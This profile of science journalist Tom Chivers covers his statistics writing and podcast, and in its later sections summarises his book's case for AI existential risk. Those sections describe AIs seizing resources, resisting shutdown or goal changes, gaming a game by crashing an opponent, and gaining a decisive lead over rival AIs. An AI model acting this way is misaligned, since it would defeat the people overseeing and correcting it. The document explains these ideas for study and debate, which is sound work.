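# Tom Chivers: British science journalist and author on AI risk

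## Who is Tom Chivers, and how did he come to write about AI?

Tom Chivers is a British science journalist who explains statistics to general readers. *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) was an early popular book about a community that fears artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. He published it three years before ChatGPT made that fear a regular subject of news coverage. Since that book, he has published a guide to the numbers in news stories and a book about probability, and he hosts a podcast on disputed science with the psychologist Stuart Ritchie.

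A few terms recur in his writing about AI. The rationalists are a community centred on the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better and worry about AI. (They have little to do with philosophical rationalists such as Descartes.) Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find where money and effort do the most good. A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. The rationalists worry that someone may build a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and that such a system, pursuing the wrong goal, would be an existential risk.

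### Education and career

Chivers came to the subject from philosophy rather than computing. He took a first-class degree in philosophy at the University of Liverpool and then a master's at King's College London's Centre of Medical Law and Ethics, according to *Tom Chivers*, his contributor biography on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. He has little formal training in mathematics. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Explaining the facts*, an interview after he won one of its prizes in 2020, he said that he finds mathematical notation "really offputting" but can follow an equation once he has written out its steps in words. He assumes that most readers are the same, so he sometimes takes whole paragraphs to explain an idea that a statistician would write in a few characters.

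Chivers joined the Daily Telegraph in 2007 and wrote comment and features there until 2014. From 2015 to 2018 he was a science writer at BuzzFeed UK. His website, *Tom Chivers*, quotes the novelist Terry Pratchett calling him "far too nice to be a journalist".

Chivers's BuzzFeed article "There's Yet Another Study Out About Drinking and Health" is typical of his work. Studies of alcohol often find a J-shaped curve, in which people who drink a little seem to fare better than people who drink nothing, and harm then rises with the amount people drink. Light drinking may not be the reason light drinkers fare better, because people who drink nothing may differ from them in other ways. Some, for example, gave up because they were already ill. Chivers explained the curve, the problem of cause and effect, and the size of the risks. The judges of the Royal Statistical Society's *Stats excellence in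 journalism awards 2018* (2018) gave him first place in the category "Explaining the facts", for making sense of what they called "extremely confusing guidelines".

He went freelance in 2018. That December he wrote in the Guardian about the rising number of over-45s arriving at hospital with drug-related mental health problems, and argued against attributing the whole rise to the 1960s. In June 2019 he wrote there about deepfakes, videos that AI fabricates to look real. He also wrote for The Transmitter about how the large amount of data from new sequencing methods was affecting genetics. His larger work of this period was his book on the rationalists.

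Chivers got to know the rationalists partly by meeting Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, first Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten, is one of the places where they gather. In July 2021 Alexander congratulated Chivers on an award, called him a "reader and commenter" of the blog, and recalled their meeting. The post is preserved as *Tom Chivers*, a page in an unofficial archive of the blog. Chivers had asked to talk informally for his book. Chivers found Alexander and his then girlfriend looking after a robot baby, of the kind schools use to teach pupils how demanding an infant is, and they had to persuade him that they were normal people and not members of "a robot cult". Alexander thought it gracious of Chivers not to make much of this in print.

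Alexander wrote the post two years after the book came out, so it does not establish whether Chivers was a regular reader before he began his research or became one because of it. It does show that he ended up on friendly terms with people he had written about. His training in philosophy probably helped too, because in 2018 the case for worrying about superintelligence rested far more on argument than on measurement, and someone with that background could follow it without being able to build AI systems.

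After the book he became science editor of UnHerd, an online magazine. Peter Barker introduced him on the podcast Research Comms as a writer who mostly covered science but also wrote about politics, foreign affairs, sport and the culture wars (Barker, 2021, *How to read statistics (and knowing when to trust them)*).

His best-known article for UnHerd was "Do we really have a 'suicidal generation'?" The Sunday Times had reported that teenage suicides had "nearly doubled in eight years" and largely blamed social media. Chivers checked the figures and found that the paper had measured the rise from the lowest year on record, so any return towards the usual level would look like a surge. He also found little evidence for the link to social media. The article won him the "Explaining the facts" award for a second time, in the Royal Statistical Society's *Statistical Excellence in Journalism Awards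 2020* (2020).

In February 2022 he moved to The i Paper, a British daily, as a science writer (Ahmed, 2022, *Chivers joins The i Paper as science writer*). He later joined Semafor, an online news company that launched in October 2022. His American publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes him as Semafor's science writer. On his own undated website, Chivers describes himself as lead writer of Flagship, a Semafor newsletter.

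### Other honours

The two prizes from the Royal Statistical Society are the ones most closely tied to particular articles. "Explaining the facts" is for stories that help the public understand a current issue or a published statistic, while a separate category, investigative journalism, is for reporters who uncover unpublished statistics. Chivers won both times for interpreting other people's statistics. His work on AI is largely similar, in that he sets out and weighs other people's arguments, and its value depends on how well he weighs them.

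In 2021 the Association of British Science Writers named Chivers British Science Journalist of the Year. The Association's *Award Winners 1966-2023* gives that title, though publishers' biographies and his own call it "science writer of the year". The Association credits him as a writer for UnHerd and doesn't name a specific article.

His 2017 honours are less well documented. According to *Tom Chivers*, his contributor biography on the Science Focus website, the Royal Statistical Society highly commended him, he won a media award from the American Psychological Society, and he was shortlisted for an Association of British Science Writers award and for a British Journalism Award in science writing. The Times later picked *The AI Does Not Hate You* as one of its science books of 2019.

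### How many books?

Chivers has written three books, but his literary agents list four. Janklow & Nesbit UK's *Tom Chivers* has separate entries for *The AI Does Not Hate You* and *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021), which are the same book. The publisher, Weidenfeld & Nicolson, changed the title for the paperback. The Transmitter's biography of Chivers, from before the summer of 2019, announces the forthcoming book under an earlier title, *The Rationalists*.

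The other two are *How to Read Numbers*, a guide to statistics in the news written with David Chivers, and *Everything Is Predictable* (2024). The latter is about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The agents date *How to Read Numbers* to 2022, but it first appeared in 2021. In *Tom Chivers*, his British publisher, Orion Books, credits him with two books before *Everything Is Predictable*, which also makes three.

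### The podcast with Stuart Ritchie

Chivers and Ritchie started their podcast in 2023 as The Studies Show. Ritchie is a Scottish psychologist who studied human intelligence and lectured at King's College London. His book *Science Fictions* (2020) is about fraud, bias, negligence and hype in research. By early August 2023, Alexander had recommended the show to readers of Astral Codex Ten, pointing them to episodes on the safety of the weight-loss drug Ozempic and on psychedelics for mental health. He recommended it "on priors", meaning on prior expectation alone, because he had never been a podcast listener.

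In September 2025 Chivers and Ritchie renamed their podcast Science Fictions, after Ritchie's book. Chivers announced the change in a post on the podcast's Substack page, assuring listeners that it was "not a power grab". The listing in *The Science Fictions Podcast* dates the post 16 September. The show also adopted the branding of its existing sponsor, Works in Progress, an online magazine about science, technology and human progress. Chivers wrote that the two of them would otherwise go on talking over each other and giggling at the journal PNAS.

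The show is weekly, and episodes usually last about an hour. The hosts go through the studies behind a disputed claim and publish notes with links to the papers, including ones that disagree with one another. They sometimes talk to researchers while preparing an episode and thank them in the notes, but they had no guests on the show for two years. The first guests appeared in August 2025, in one of the extra episodes for paying subscribers. It was about Britain's Online Safety Act, and Ritchie missed it.

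Many episodes are about how science goes wrong. One covers paper mills, businesses that produce and sell bogus research papers, and another covers retractions. In December 2025 the hosts discussed a New Yorker article that cast doubt on the neurologist Oliver Sacks's case histories. A January 2026 episode, which Chivers and Ritchie describe in *Science Fictions*, covers the "many analysts" problem, in which several research teams given the same data and the same question reach different answers. This is a problem for anyone who cites a single study to settle an argument, as journalists often do.

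Chivers has also returned to both of his prizewinning subjects on The Studies Show. In a September 2024 episode on alcohol, the hosts asked whether the J-curve is real. In another, they discussed the dispute between the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who blames phones and social media for young people's poor mental health, and researchers who interpret the same studies differently. The podcast was still running in August 2026, when Chivers and Ritchie looked at whether screening more people for cancer does as much good as it seems it should, in an episode dated 11 August.

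Chivers and Ritchie changed the format of The Studies Show for an episode on the possibility of an AI apocalypse. Ritchie played a sceptic and questioned Chivers as the author of a book on the subject. The episode notes refer listeners to Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers and to an essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee on why existential risk from AI does not worry him. One listener commented that it was the first episode they had "any real gripe with", because it had been "extremely credulous" towards people with a strong interest in overstating how fast AI was developing. That is one person's comment, but the objection is fair to put to any journalist whose main sources on a technology work in the field.

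By January 2024 Ritchie had joined Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, where he works in communications. On his Bluesky profile, Ritchie, *Stuart Ritchie*, he lists "Comms at Anthropic" a line or two above the link to the podcast. The podcast's sponsor also names his employer, in Works in Progress' *Stuart Ritchie*. Someone who only listens to the show would see neither page, so the hosts would need to mention the job on air as well. His job hardly matters for an episode on medical marijuana or dark matter, but when the subject is AI, his employer has a stake in the answer, and listeners would look to Chivers, who has no such job, for an independent view.

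## What does he teach readers about numbers in the news?

When Chivers writes about statistics, he usually asks what else readers need to know before drawing a conclusion from a number. He did this with Covid-19 in his 2020 articles for UnHerd, and with the news in general in *How to Read Numbers*, which he wrote with his cousin David Chivers, an economist at Durham University. In *Everything Is Predictable*, he argued that Bayes' theorem describes nearly every kind of good reasoning.

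### How to Read Numbers

The cousins recalled in BBC Science Focus' *Tom Chivers and David Chivers on how to understand statistics* that they had the idea while complaining in private Twitter messages about a news story with bad numbers. They wrote the proposal in January or February 2020, and their agent suggested mentioning the new virus in China. By the time the book came out in March 2021, readers had been looking at infection figures for a year.

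The book has about 200 pages, in short chapters that mostly deal with one kind of mistake each. Tom Chivers does not blame these mistakes mainly on dishonesty. He told BBC Science Focus that journalists tend to be better with words than with numbers, and that they need surprising stories. Scientists need surprising results to get published, so both scientists and journalists have already selected a statistic for being surprising before anyone reads it in a newspaper.

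The simplest of the mistakes is to report a relative risk without the absolute one. Suppose that eating burnt toast raises the risk of a hernia by 50%. If two people in every 10,000 would have had a hernia anyway, the toast adds one more. Chivers gives a real example, that eating bacon every day raises the risk of a particular cancer by about 20%. Speaking from memory, he put the chance that this would ever affect a given person at about one in 90. His figures imply that the risk rises from about 5.6% to 6.7%, which matters, but much less than a headline about a 20% increase suggests.

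Small samples mislead because a few unusual people can shift the average a long way. Tom Chivers and his cousin David give the example of a study testing whether washing their hands makes fifteen undergraduates feel less guilty. If many laboratories run such studies and journals print only the striking results, readers will mostly see flukes. A bigger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct bias. David Chivers pointed out that a sample of Twitter users may represent Twitter well but the population badly, and adding more Twitter users would not change that.

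Confounding occurs when two things correlate because a third factor affects both. Ice cream sales and drownings both go up in hot weather, though neither causes the other. A less obvious example is the link between vaping and smoking cannabis. People who seek out new sensations may be more likely to do both, in which case stopping them from vaping would not keep them off cannabis. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns participants to groups at random, regardless of their character.

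Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for hitting it. English schools once had to get a certain share of pupils to five GCSE passes at grade C or above. Some teachers concentrated on pupils at the boundary between D and C and neglected the rest. The published figure went up without much benefit to most children. In April 2020 Matt Hancock, then health secretary, promised 100,000 Covid tests a day by the end of the month, and Tom Chivers expected something similar to happen. By his account, officials began counting antibody tests and tests they had posted but nobody had taken yet, and they counted a person twice if the first test failed. He still thought the growth in testing was impressive. David Chivers added that targets can do good as long as people don't judge success by them alone. Tom Chivers has said that he could have written much of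 *The AI Does Not Hate You* as "like Goodhart's law, but more so".

*How to Read Numbers* ends with eleven rules for journalists, which the cousins also put online as *The Statistical Style Guide*. The first is "Put numbers into context". For example, six million tons of sewage dumped in the North Sea each year sounds terrible if readers aren't told that the sea holds 54 thousand billion tons of water. That comparison can mislead too, since the sewage may still do harm if it collects near the coast. Other rules are to give absolute risks, link to the original source, and print the range around a forecast. A prediction that the economy will grow by 2.4% looks less exact beside an uncertainty interval from −1.1% to +5.9%. The last rule is "If you get it wrong, admit it".

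A busy reporter could follow most of these rules, which require only one more number or link. The rules on p-hacking (reanalysing data until something looks significant) and on whether a study fairly represents its field are much harder. Chivers concedes that it is a lot to ask journalists to catch errors that scientists miss. The cousins also started a campaign to get news organisations to adopt the guide. In *The world is changing*, on Durham University's website, David Chivers asked how they would know whether they had made a difference.

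Reviewers liked *How to Read Numbers* (2021), with some reservations. A popular-science book blog found a few jokes heavy-handed and suspected that the authors would be "largely preaching to the converted". The reviewer also thought the one major omission was spurious accuracy, though the book's rule about forecasts covers part of it. Stephen Bush, in the Big Issue, called the book light and fun, and disclosed that Tom Chivers had once been one of his superiors. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust praised the clear explanations but noted that there are quite a few books on similar topics.

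### Bayes' theorem and the base rate

*Everything Is Predictable* grew out of one problem that the earlier book also covers, which is what a positive test result means. The answer comes from a formula that Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman and amateur mathematician, worked out in an essay that a friend published after his death:

P(A|B) = P(B|A) × P(A) / P(B)

Here P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. P(A) is the probability of A before we know about B, which Bayesians call the prior. In a medical test, A is having the disease and B is testing positive, so the prior is the base rate, or how common the disease is.

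Chivers's example is breast cancer screening, as the actuary James Lynch, in *Bayes Knew You Were Going to Read This Review*, relates. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false positive for 10% of women without cancer. Of 100,000 women, 1,000 have cancer and 800 of them test positive. Of the 99,000 who don't have it, 9,900 also test positive. That makes 10,700 positive results, of which 800 are correct, or about 7.5%. The formula gives the same answer:

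0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 0.075

The false positives outnumber the true ones because there are 99 times as many healthy women as women with cancer. If the same test went to a group in which 10% had cancer, there would be 8,000 true positives and 9,000 false ones, and a positive result would be right 47% of the time. Lynch suspects that Chivers made the percentages up. The argument works even if he did, but readers shouldn't treat the percentages as data from real mammograms.

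This is also why a single figure for a test's "accuracy" is of little use. Tommy Blanchard (2026) opens *Everything is Predictable*, a review of the book, with this complaint. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that always comes back negative is right 99% of the time but never finds a case.

### Covid at UnHerd

Chivers had used the same calculation four years earlier. In spring 2020 politicians were discussing "immunity passports", which would let people who had recovered from Covid-19 leave lockdown if they tested positive for antibodies. In *How far away are immunity passports*, published on 7 April, Chivers (2020) assumed that 3% of the population had had the disease and that a test was 95% accurate both for people who had had it and for people who hadn't. If a million people were tested at random, 28,500 would correctly test positive and 48,500 would falsely test positive, so just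 over a third of the passports would go to people who were immune.

He left open the possibility of passports. If officials tested only people who had had the main symptoms, and 60% of them had really had the disease, there would be 570,000 true positives and 20,000 false ones, so a positive result would be right 97% of the time. He argued that the government should first use antibody tests to find out how far the virus had spread, because nobody could interpret an individual's result without that figure.

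Government advisers gave much the same warning a month later. Samuel Horti (2020), in *Antibody tests would give many people a false immunity result*, reported their estimate that 28% of positive results would be false if a test was 98% accurate and 5% of people had antibodies. The government later spent £75m on a million AbC-19 antibody tests. According to Stephen Armstrong's BMJ news report *Covid-19*, an independent study suggested that about one in five positives would be false if 10% of users had been infected. The warning held up, although these tests were better than the one Chivers had imagined. Even at the 3% rate he assumed, about 60% of positive results from a 98% accurate test would have been correct.

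His advice about surveys needed more care. He wrote that testing more people would give a more accurate estimate of how many had had the disease. Testing more people reduces random error, but not errors in the test itself. The journal article *Test, test, test for COVID-19 antibodies* (June 2020) points out that such an estimate is accurate only if false positives and false negatives are roughly equal in number. In Chivers's example there were 48,500 false positives and only 1,500 false negatives, so simply counting positive results would put past infections at 7.7% when the truth was 3%. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the test's error rates precisely, and he did specify a "well-validated" test. But if they believed the false-positive rate was 5% when it was really 4%, their corrected estimate would be about 2%, however many people they tested.

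In May he turned to the R value, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. The epidemiologist John Edmunds had told MPs on 7 May that R had gone up during lockdown, which sounded as if people were breaking the rules. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020) records the session. In "We should be very wary of the R value" (UnHerd, 12 May), Chivers showed how the average could rise while the situation improved everywhere. If 1,000 infected people in the community each infect two others, and 1,000 in care homes each infect three, the average is 2.5. If after lockdown there are 100 in the community, infecting one person each, and 900 in care homes, infecting 2.8 each, R has fallen in both places. But the average has risen to 2.62, because care homes now make up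 nine-tenths of the cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Chivers said he did not know the real numbers and was relying on Edmunds for the claim that something like this had happened. Three days later, an official estimate put R between 0.7 and 1.0, with infections very likely falling, according to the Science Museum Group's *Coronavirus from R to lifting lockdown*. That fits his view that lockdown was working, but a single national figure can't show whether care homes had pushed the average up. Chivers also quoted the statistician Kevin McConway's worry that the overall R might be the one that mattered, since infections in care homes could spread back into the community.

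By April 2021 Chivers had twice changed his own comparison in another story, the reports linking the AstraZeneca vaccine to blood clots. He first compared the reports with the usual rate of clots in the population. He then decided that a rare clot in the brain was the better comparison, and later that the real signal was that clot combined with a low platelet count. A few very unusual cases can go unnoticed in a large total of ordinary ones. He told BBC Science Focus that the difficulty was never the arithmetic but choosing the right base rate, which Bayes' theorem doesn't provide.

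### Does Bayes explain everything?

Chivers's aims in *Everything Is Predictable* go well beyond medical tests. In the BJKS Podcast episode *Tom Chivers*, he said he wanted to help people build a Bayesian way of looking at the world. Someone starts with a belief held to some degree and revises it when new evidence arrives, by an amount that depends on the strength of both the belief and the evidence. He thinks this describes how people learn, how science should work and how good forecasters operate, and the rationalists treat it as a standard for their own thinking. In *Can you predict the future?*, an extract from the book's introduction, Chivers compares life to poker rather than chess, because people have to act on partial information.

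Most scientists instead use frequentist statistics, which its supporters developed partly to keep personal belief out of science. Their usual tool is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. If someone rolls a die three times and gets three sixes, the p-value is one in 216, or about 0.005, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. That is not the probability that the die is fair, which also depends on how common loaded dice are. If one die in a thousand is loaded and always lands on six, a die that has just rolled three sixes still has about an 82% chance of being fair. Chivers blames confusion between these two probabilities for part of the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the experiments.

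Frequentists object that a scientific theory has no base rate, because nobody can count the universes in which it is true the way they can count the loaded dice in a drawer or the women with breast cancer in a population. The prior has to come from someone's judgement, so two scientists with the same data may reach different answers.

Chivers replies that anyone who wants to know how likely a hypothesis is to be true "simply cannot avoid priors", as Michael Rosen quotes him in the Washington Examiner's *Everyone’s a Bayesian now* (2024). He admits that choosing a good prior is not a "trivial or obvious task", but scientists already build on earlier work. He also argues that fairly little evidence can overturn even a very strong prior. Suppose a sceptic gives a theory one chance in 1,000 and a colleague gives it one in ten. After three independent results, each ten times more likely if the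 theory is true than if it is false, the sceptic is at about 50% and the colleague at 99%. After three more such results, both are above 99.8%.

This is a good answer where evidence is plentiful and both sides agree on how much each result should count. Where evidence is scarce, or they disagree about what it means, their views can stay far apart indefinitely. The theorem can't show whose starting view was right, but using it at least requires them to state those views.

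In *Book review* (2024), on the rationalist website LessWrong, Peter McCluskey accepts most of Chivers's case but thinks he overlooks the philosopher Deborah Mayo's point that p-values can help show whether an experiment was large enough. McCluskey also stresses that journals and scientists gain from surprising results. If only one journal switched to Bayesian methods, it would have fewer surprising results to print, so better statistics alone would probably not have prevented the replication crisis.

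The claim about the brain is the most ambitious. Many researchers think that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and corrects itself when it is wrong. Chivers illustrates this with a mask whose hollow back appears to bulge outwards. On the Bayesian account, a lifetime of seeing faces that stick out creates a prior strong enough to override what the eyes take in. Some researchers also suggest that depressed people have negative priors too strong for good news to shift, while people with schizophrenia have priors that are too weak. Lynch notes that Chivers becomes a little sceptical at this point, with good reason, because researchers who can choose the strength of the prior after they have seen the behaviour can fit almost any behaviour. Chivers told the podcast that "describe" was a better word than "explain" for what Bayes does here.

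### How reviewers received the second book

The Royal Society shortlisted *Everything Is Predictable* for its 2024 science book prize, and most reviews were warm. McCluskey recommended it as the standard introduction to the Bayesian worldview but doubted that it would win many converts. Lynch thought it had too many examples and wished Chivers had worked through the formula at least once. Chalkdust's reviewer found the mathematics easy to follow but spotted placeholder text in one of the figures. The book got one of the 56 votes in the magazine's readers' poll, though the cousins' style guide warns about small, self-selected samples like this one.

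Alexander Masters (2024) made the harshest criticism in his Spectator review, *Bayes's Theorem*. He called the book remarkable and bold, but the argument between Bayesians and frequentists left him "muddled and cross". He preferred the chapter on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize, and the contestant may switch. Masters wrote that he understood the puzzle for the first time, but then gave the chance of winning by switching as one half. It is two-thirds, because the first door keeps its one-third chance. Rosen, an equally enthusiastic reviewer, defined the p-value as the likelihood that the null hypothesis is incorrect, the confusion Chivers wrote the book to clear up.

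## What did his book on the rationalists argue, and was it fair?

*The AI Does Not Hate You* came out in June 2019. It explains why a superintelligence might destroy humanity and profiles the rationalists.

The title comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that people are made of atoms it may have another use for. He meant that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing some unrelated goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book review* (October 2019), compares this to what humans did to the woolly mammoth and the moa.

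Anyone who knew only the first half of the line could easily misread the title. Paul Crowley, a Google engineer who appears in the book, said that many people thought it was about AI being good. In 2021 Chivers told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that a new editor had renamed the paperback because she thought the book was more about the rationalists than about AI. He suspected that weak sales were also a reason.

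### How he reported it

Chivers came to the subject by reviewing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the Telegraph. He recalled in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, that many other reviewers missed Bostrom's point and joked about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Crowley emailed to say that Chivers had understood the book, and suggested more reading. By 2016 Chivers had finished the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays, and was working through the whole archive of Slate Star Codex. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, Chivers wrote about the match for BuzzFeed, and a literary agent told him to write a book about the rationalists.

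Chivers went to Berkeley, California, and tried to get people to talk to him, but many were wary. One Reddit user warned that the book would be a hatchet job. Alexander, who had already spoken to Chivers, publicly bet $1,000 for charity that it would not be, and the user conceded a couple of years later. Yudkowsky refused an interview and answered only technical questions, by Skype according to Aaronson and by email according to Chivers.

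Chivers also went to meetups in Berkeley and London, where nobody made small talk and his jokes fell flat. The London group spent about an hour of its 90-minute meetup agreeing on rules for the discussion. In Berkeley, the AI researcher Katja Grace noticed that he had given two incompatible reasons for writing the book and asked him which one he meant.

### The case for worrying about AI

Chivers thinks it is a mistake to imagine an AI as a sort of person, according to Janklow & Nesbit's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, his agents' summary of the book. People tend to do this because humans are the only general intelligence they have met. But evolution shaped human minds haphazardly, and there is no reason for an artificial one to turn out the same. An AI could therefore be extremely good at solving problems without caring about anything that people care about. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis,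 which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. On this view, a far more intelligent version of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would play better but still aim only to win at chess.

Chivers also talked to people who rejected this. One AI researcher told him that the premise was "silly, and not really in keeping with what 'intelligence' means" (quoted in Steven Poole's 2019 Spectator review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*). This is partly a dispute about a word. If "intelligence" includes wisdom, a machine that destroyed the world would not count as intelligent, but it would be no less dangerous. The researcher's objection is stronger if he meant that a machine able to outwit people must understand them well enough to know what they really want. Chivers granted something like this on Greenberg's podcast,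 but said that an AI might know that people didn't want an outcome and still not care, because nobody had made it care.

Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which Chen (2014) describes in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, illustrates where that could lead. Someone gives a very capable AI a harmless instruction to make paperclips but forgets to say when to stop. The AI follows the instruction exactly. It turns all the available matter on Earth, including people, into paperclips and then keeps going.

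In *AI* (2019), an extract from the book in the Church Times, Chivers uses the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to explain why an AI would keep pursuing a goal it seems to have met. Mickey Mouse sets the broom to filling a cauldron and cannot make it stop. An AI of the kind Chivers describes has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full. If one more bucket raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, the expected score rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. Flooding the floor doesn't lower the score, so the broom fetches another bucket.

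The book also gives a real example, in which researchers had programs play noughts and crosses against each other on an enormous board. One program began making moves billions of squares away, and its opponent crashed trying to model a board of that size and lost by default. This is good evidence that even simple programs find ways of winning that nobody intended. But the behaviour was harmless, and the researchers could stop the program at any time.

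A superintelligence might not let people switch it off. An AI can make more paperclips, or win more chess games, if it has more materials and computing power, and it can do neither if it is switched off. Most goals therefore give a system a reason to gain resources, protect itself and stop anyone from changing the goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist reprograms to enjoy burning books, which would be worse than being destroyed by the agent's original standards.

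Chivers illustrates this with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Suppose getting home is worth 10 points, running aground is worth 0, and hearing the song adds 1. If Odysseus blocks his ears, he gets 10. If he listens with his hands free, he hits the rocks and gets 1 at most. If he listens while tied to the mast, he gets 11, so his best plan is to stop his future self from making the decision.

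Chivers asked Crowley, in a diner in Mountain View, whether a superintelligence might simply realise that its goal was silly. Crowley imagined a superintelligent Deep Blue that had turned Jupiter into a computer and begun to sense that something mattered more than chess. He said it would make sure never to have that thought again, because the thought wouldn't help it win at chess. Chivers found this less alien than it sounds. If someone offered to take away his children after making him stop caring about them, he would resist, even though his future self would be content.

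Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, gave Chivers a different view. He pointed out that anyone could write a program that scrambled its own goals, though it wouldn't be much use. An AI built to cure cancer might become fascinated by birds after three days. This weakens the claim that an AI would inevitably guard its goals, since that depends on how people build it. Shanahan thought a stable goal was the first requirement for safety, and that people could probably achieve it. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy funds research on AI safety, thought too much stability could also do harm. If someone had built a superintelligence in 1800 and fixed its values permanently, the world would still be living by those values.

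In his 2019 *Book review*, Peter McCluskey, a rationalist who knows many of the people in the book, found two further gaps. He thought the chess example works for a simple AI but was less sure about one with complicated, human-like goals. He also wondered whether the Sirens changed what Odysseus wanted or only persuaded him of something false about how to get it. The difference matters because an AI that has only learned new facts still has its old goal and no reason to resist the change.

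McCluskey also thought that Chivers gave only "vague hints" about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists expect the first AI past some threshold to gain a decisive lead over all the others, a position McCluskey calls controversial. Without such a lead, a badly aligned AI might still do great damage, but it would have powerful opponents, and it would be much harder to argue that humans would go extinct.

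The remedies in the book are less developed. Chivers reports that Karnofsky wanted governments and companies to sign treaties promising outside scrutiny of any human-level AI before switching it on, though companies might lie. McCluskey replied that lying was not the only problem, because developers might switch on hundreds or even millions of systems that they hoped would reach human level. That would be far too many for anyone to inspect, so a treaty would have to identify the few design choices worth checking.

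### A short history of the rationalists

The rationalists grew out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Chivers traces their history from the 1990s, including SL4, an email list where Yudkowsky and others discussed superintelligence. In the second half of the 2000s, their ideas spread through two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which Asterisk's *More Was Possible* also describes.

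A group worried about AI came to focus on reasoning through Yudkowsky's Sequences. To show why AI was dangerous, Yudkowsky had to explain what intelligence was, then how human intelligence differed from other kinds, and so on. Chivers compares this to pulling a loose thread and unravelling the whole jumper. He spends seven chapters on biases, the systematic errors in human thinking, and ends with the one he calls most important, which is that knowing about biases can make people more biased. McCluskey complained that Chivers then drops the problem, although it raises an obvious doubt about whether reading the Sequences makes anyone more rational.

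Chivers also describes the "semi-death of LessWrong", when the site went quiet and its readers scattered. One likely reason is that Yudkowsky had written most of what he wanted to write there. The economist Robin Hanson blamed the founders, telling Chivers they were creative people, "full of themselves", who thought they had to rebuild everything from scratch. McCluskey thinks this fits some failed rationalist start-ups but not LessWrong, which mostly copied existing sites. Chivers missed the site's revival, which its new team had announced in June 2017. In *Discussion Thread*, a set of readers' comments on LessWrong, someone responsible for the site pointed this out but allowed that the relaunch's success might not have been obvious when Chivers was reporting.

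According to Chivers, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was decisive in bringing the idea to people like Bill Gates and Elon Musk and to government officials. The book's influence is hard to isolate because AI was also improving quickly at the time. Aaronson, for one, cited progress in machine learning as a reason for taking human-level AI more seriously.

### Crowley's remark and the verdict

While Chivers was researching the book, Crowley told him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age." This could mean that an AI would kill them or that a friendly superintelligence would end ageing. *Mind of its own* (2019), a Church Times leading article about the book, says the remark haunted Chivers, who ended up in tears.

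Chivers took his fear to Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs courses in reasoning. She led him through an exercise called internal double crux. In the ordinary version, two people look for the fact on which their disagreement depends. If one of them favours school uniforms only because they reduce bullying, evidence that uniforms don't reduce it should settle the matter. In the internal version, one person does this with two of their own conflicting attitudes. McCluskey thought Chivers described the exercise very well, but estimated that it was perhaps 3% of what CFAR teaches. The exercise can help someone find out what their fear depends on, but they still need outside evidence to know whether the fear is justified.

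In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Chivers concludes that AI is not certain to wipe people out, but that the danger isn't "so unlikely we can ignore it". He adds that there is a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the readers of SL4 and LessWrong saved the world. The economics blog Marginal Revolution printed this conclusion before the book was published.

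That phrase is his estimate of the chance that the rationalists will have saved the world, not of the chance of doom. For them to have saved it, the danger must have been real and their work must have helped, so he presumably thinks the danger alone is somewhat likelier. He puts no number on either, which makes his verdict hard to prove wrong and vaguer than the cousins' later advice to journalists about forecasts would allow. Whether people can ignore an unlikely disaster also depends on how bad it would be, which is the expected-value argument he took up in later writing.

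### Cults, feminism and the far right

Chivers addresses the charges against the community in a part of the book called "The Dark Sides", where he concludes that the rationalists aren't a cult. One sceptic had called them a "sex cult", partly because polyamory, having several partners with everyone's agreement, is more common among them than elsewhere. Chivers covers polyamory, but he argues in a chapter of the same part that "you can't psychoanalyze your way to the truth". That is right about the AI argument, since a cult could still be correct about a danger, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to join the group or trust its leaders.

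His chapter on feminism centres on a comment that Aaronson posted on his own blog in late 2014, during a discussion of sexual harassment. Aaronson wrote that as a young man he had been terrified that women would think him a creep if they knew he was attracted to them. He had had suicidal thoughts and had begged a psychiatrist for drugs that would chemically castrate him. He described himself as 97% on board with feminism, but because of this history he didn't recognise himself in articles about the "male privilege" of nerds. Some feminist bloggers attacked the comment, and one called it "a yalp of entitlement". Alexander replied with a furious defence of about 10,000 words, arguing that privilege doesn't run along a single scale and that society can make both women in science and shy male nerds miserable, in different ways.

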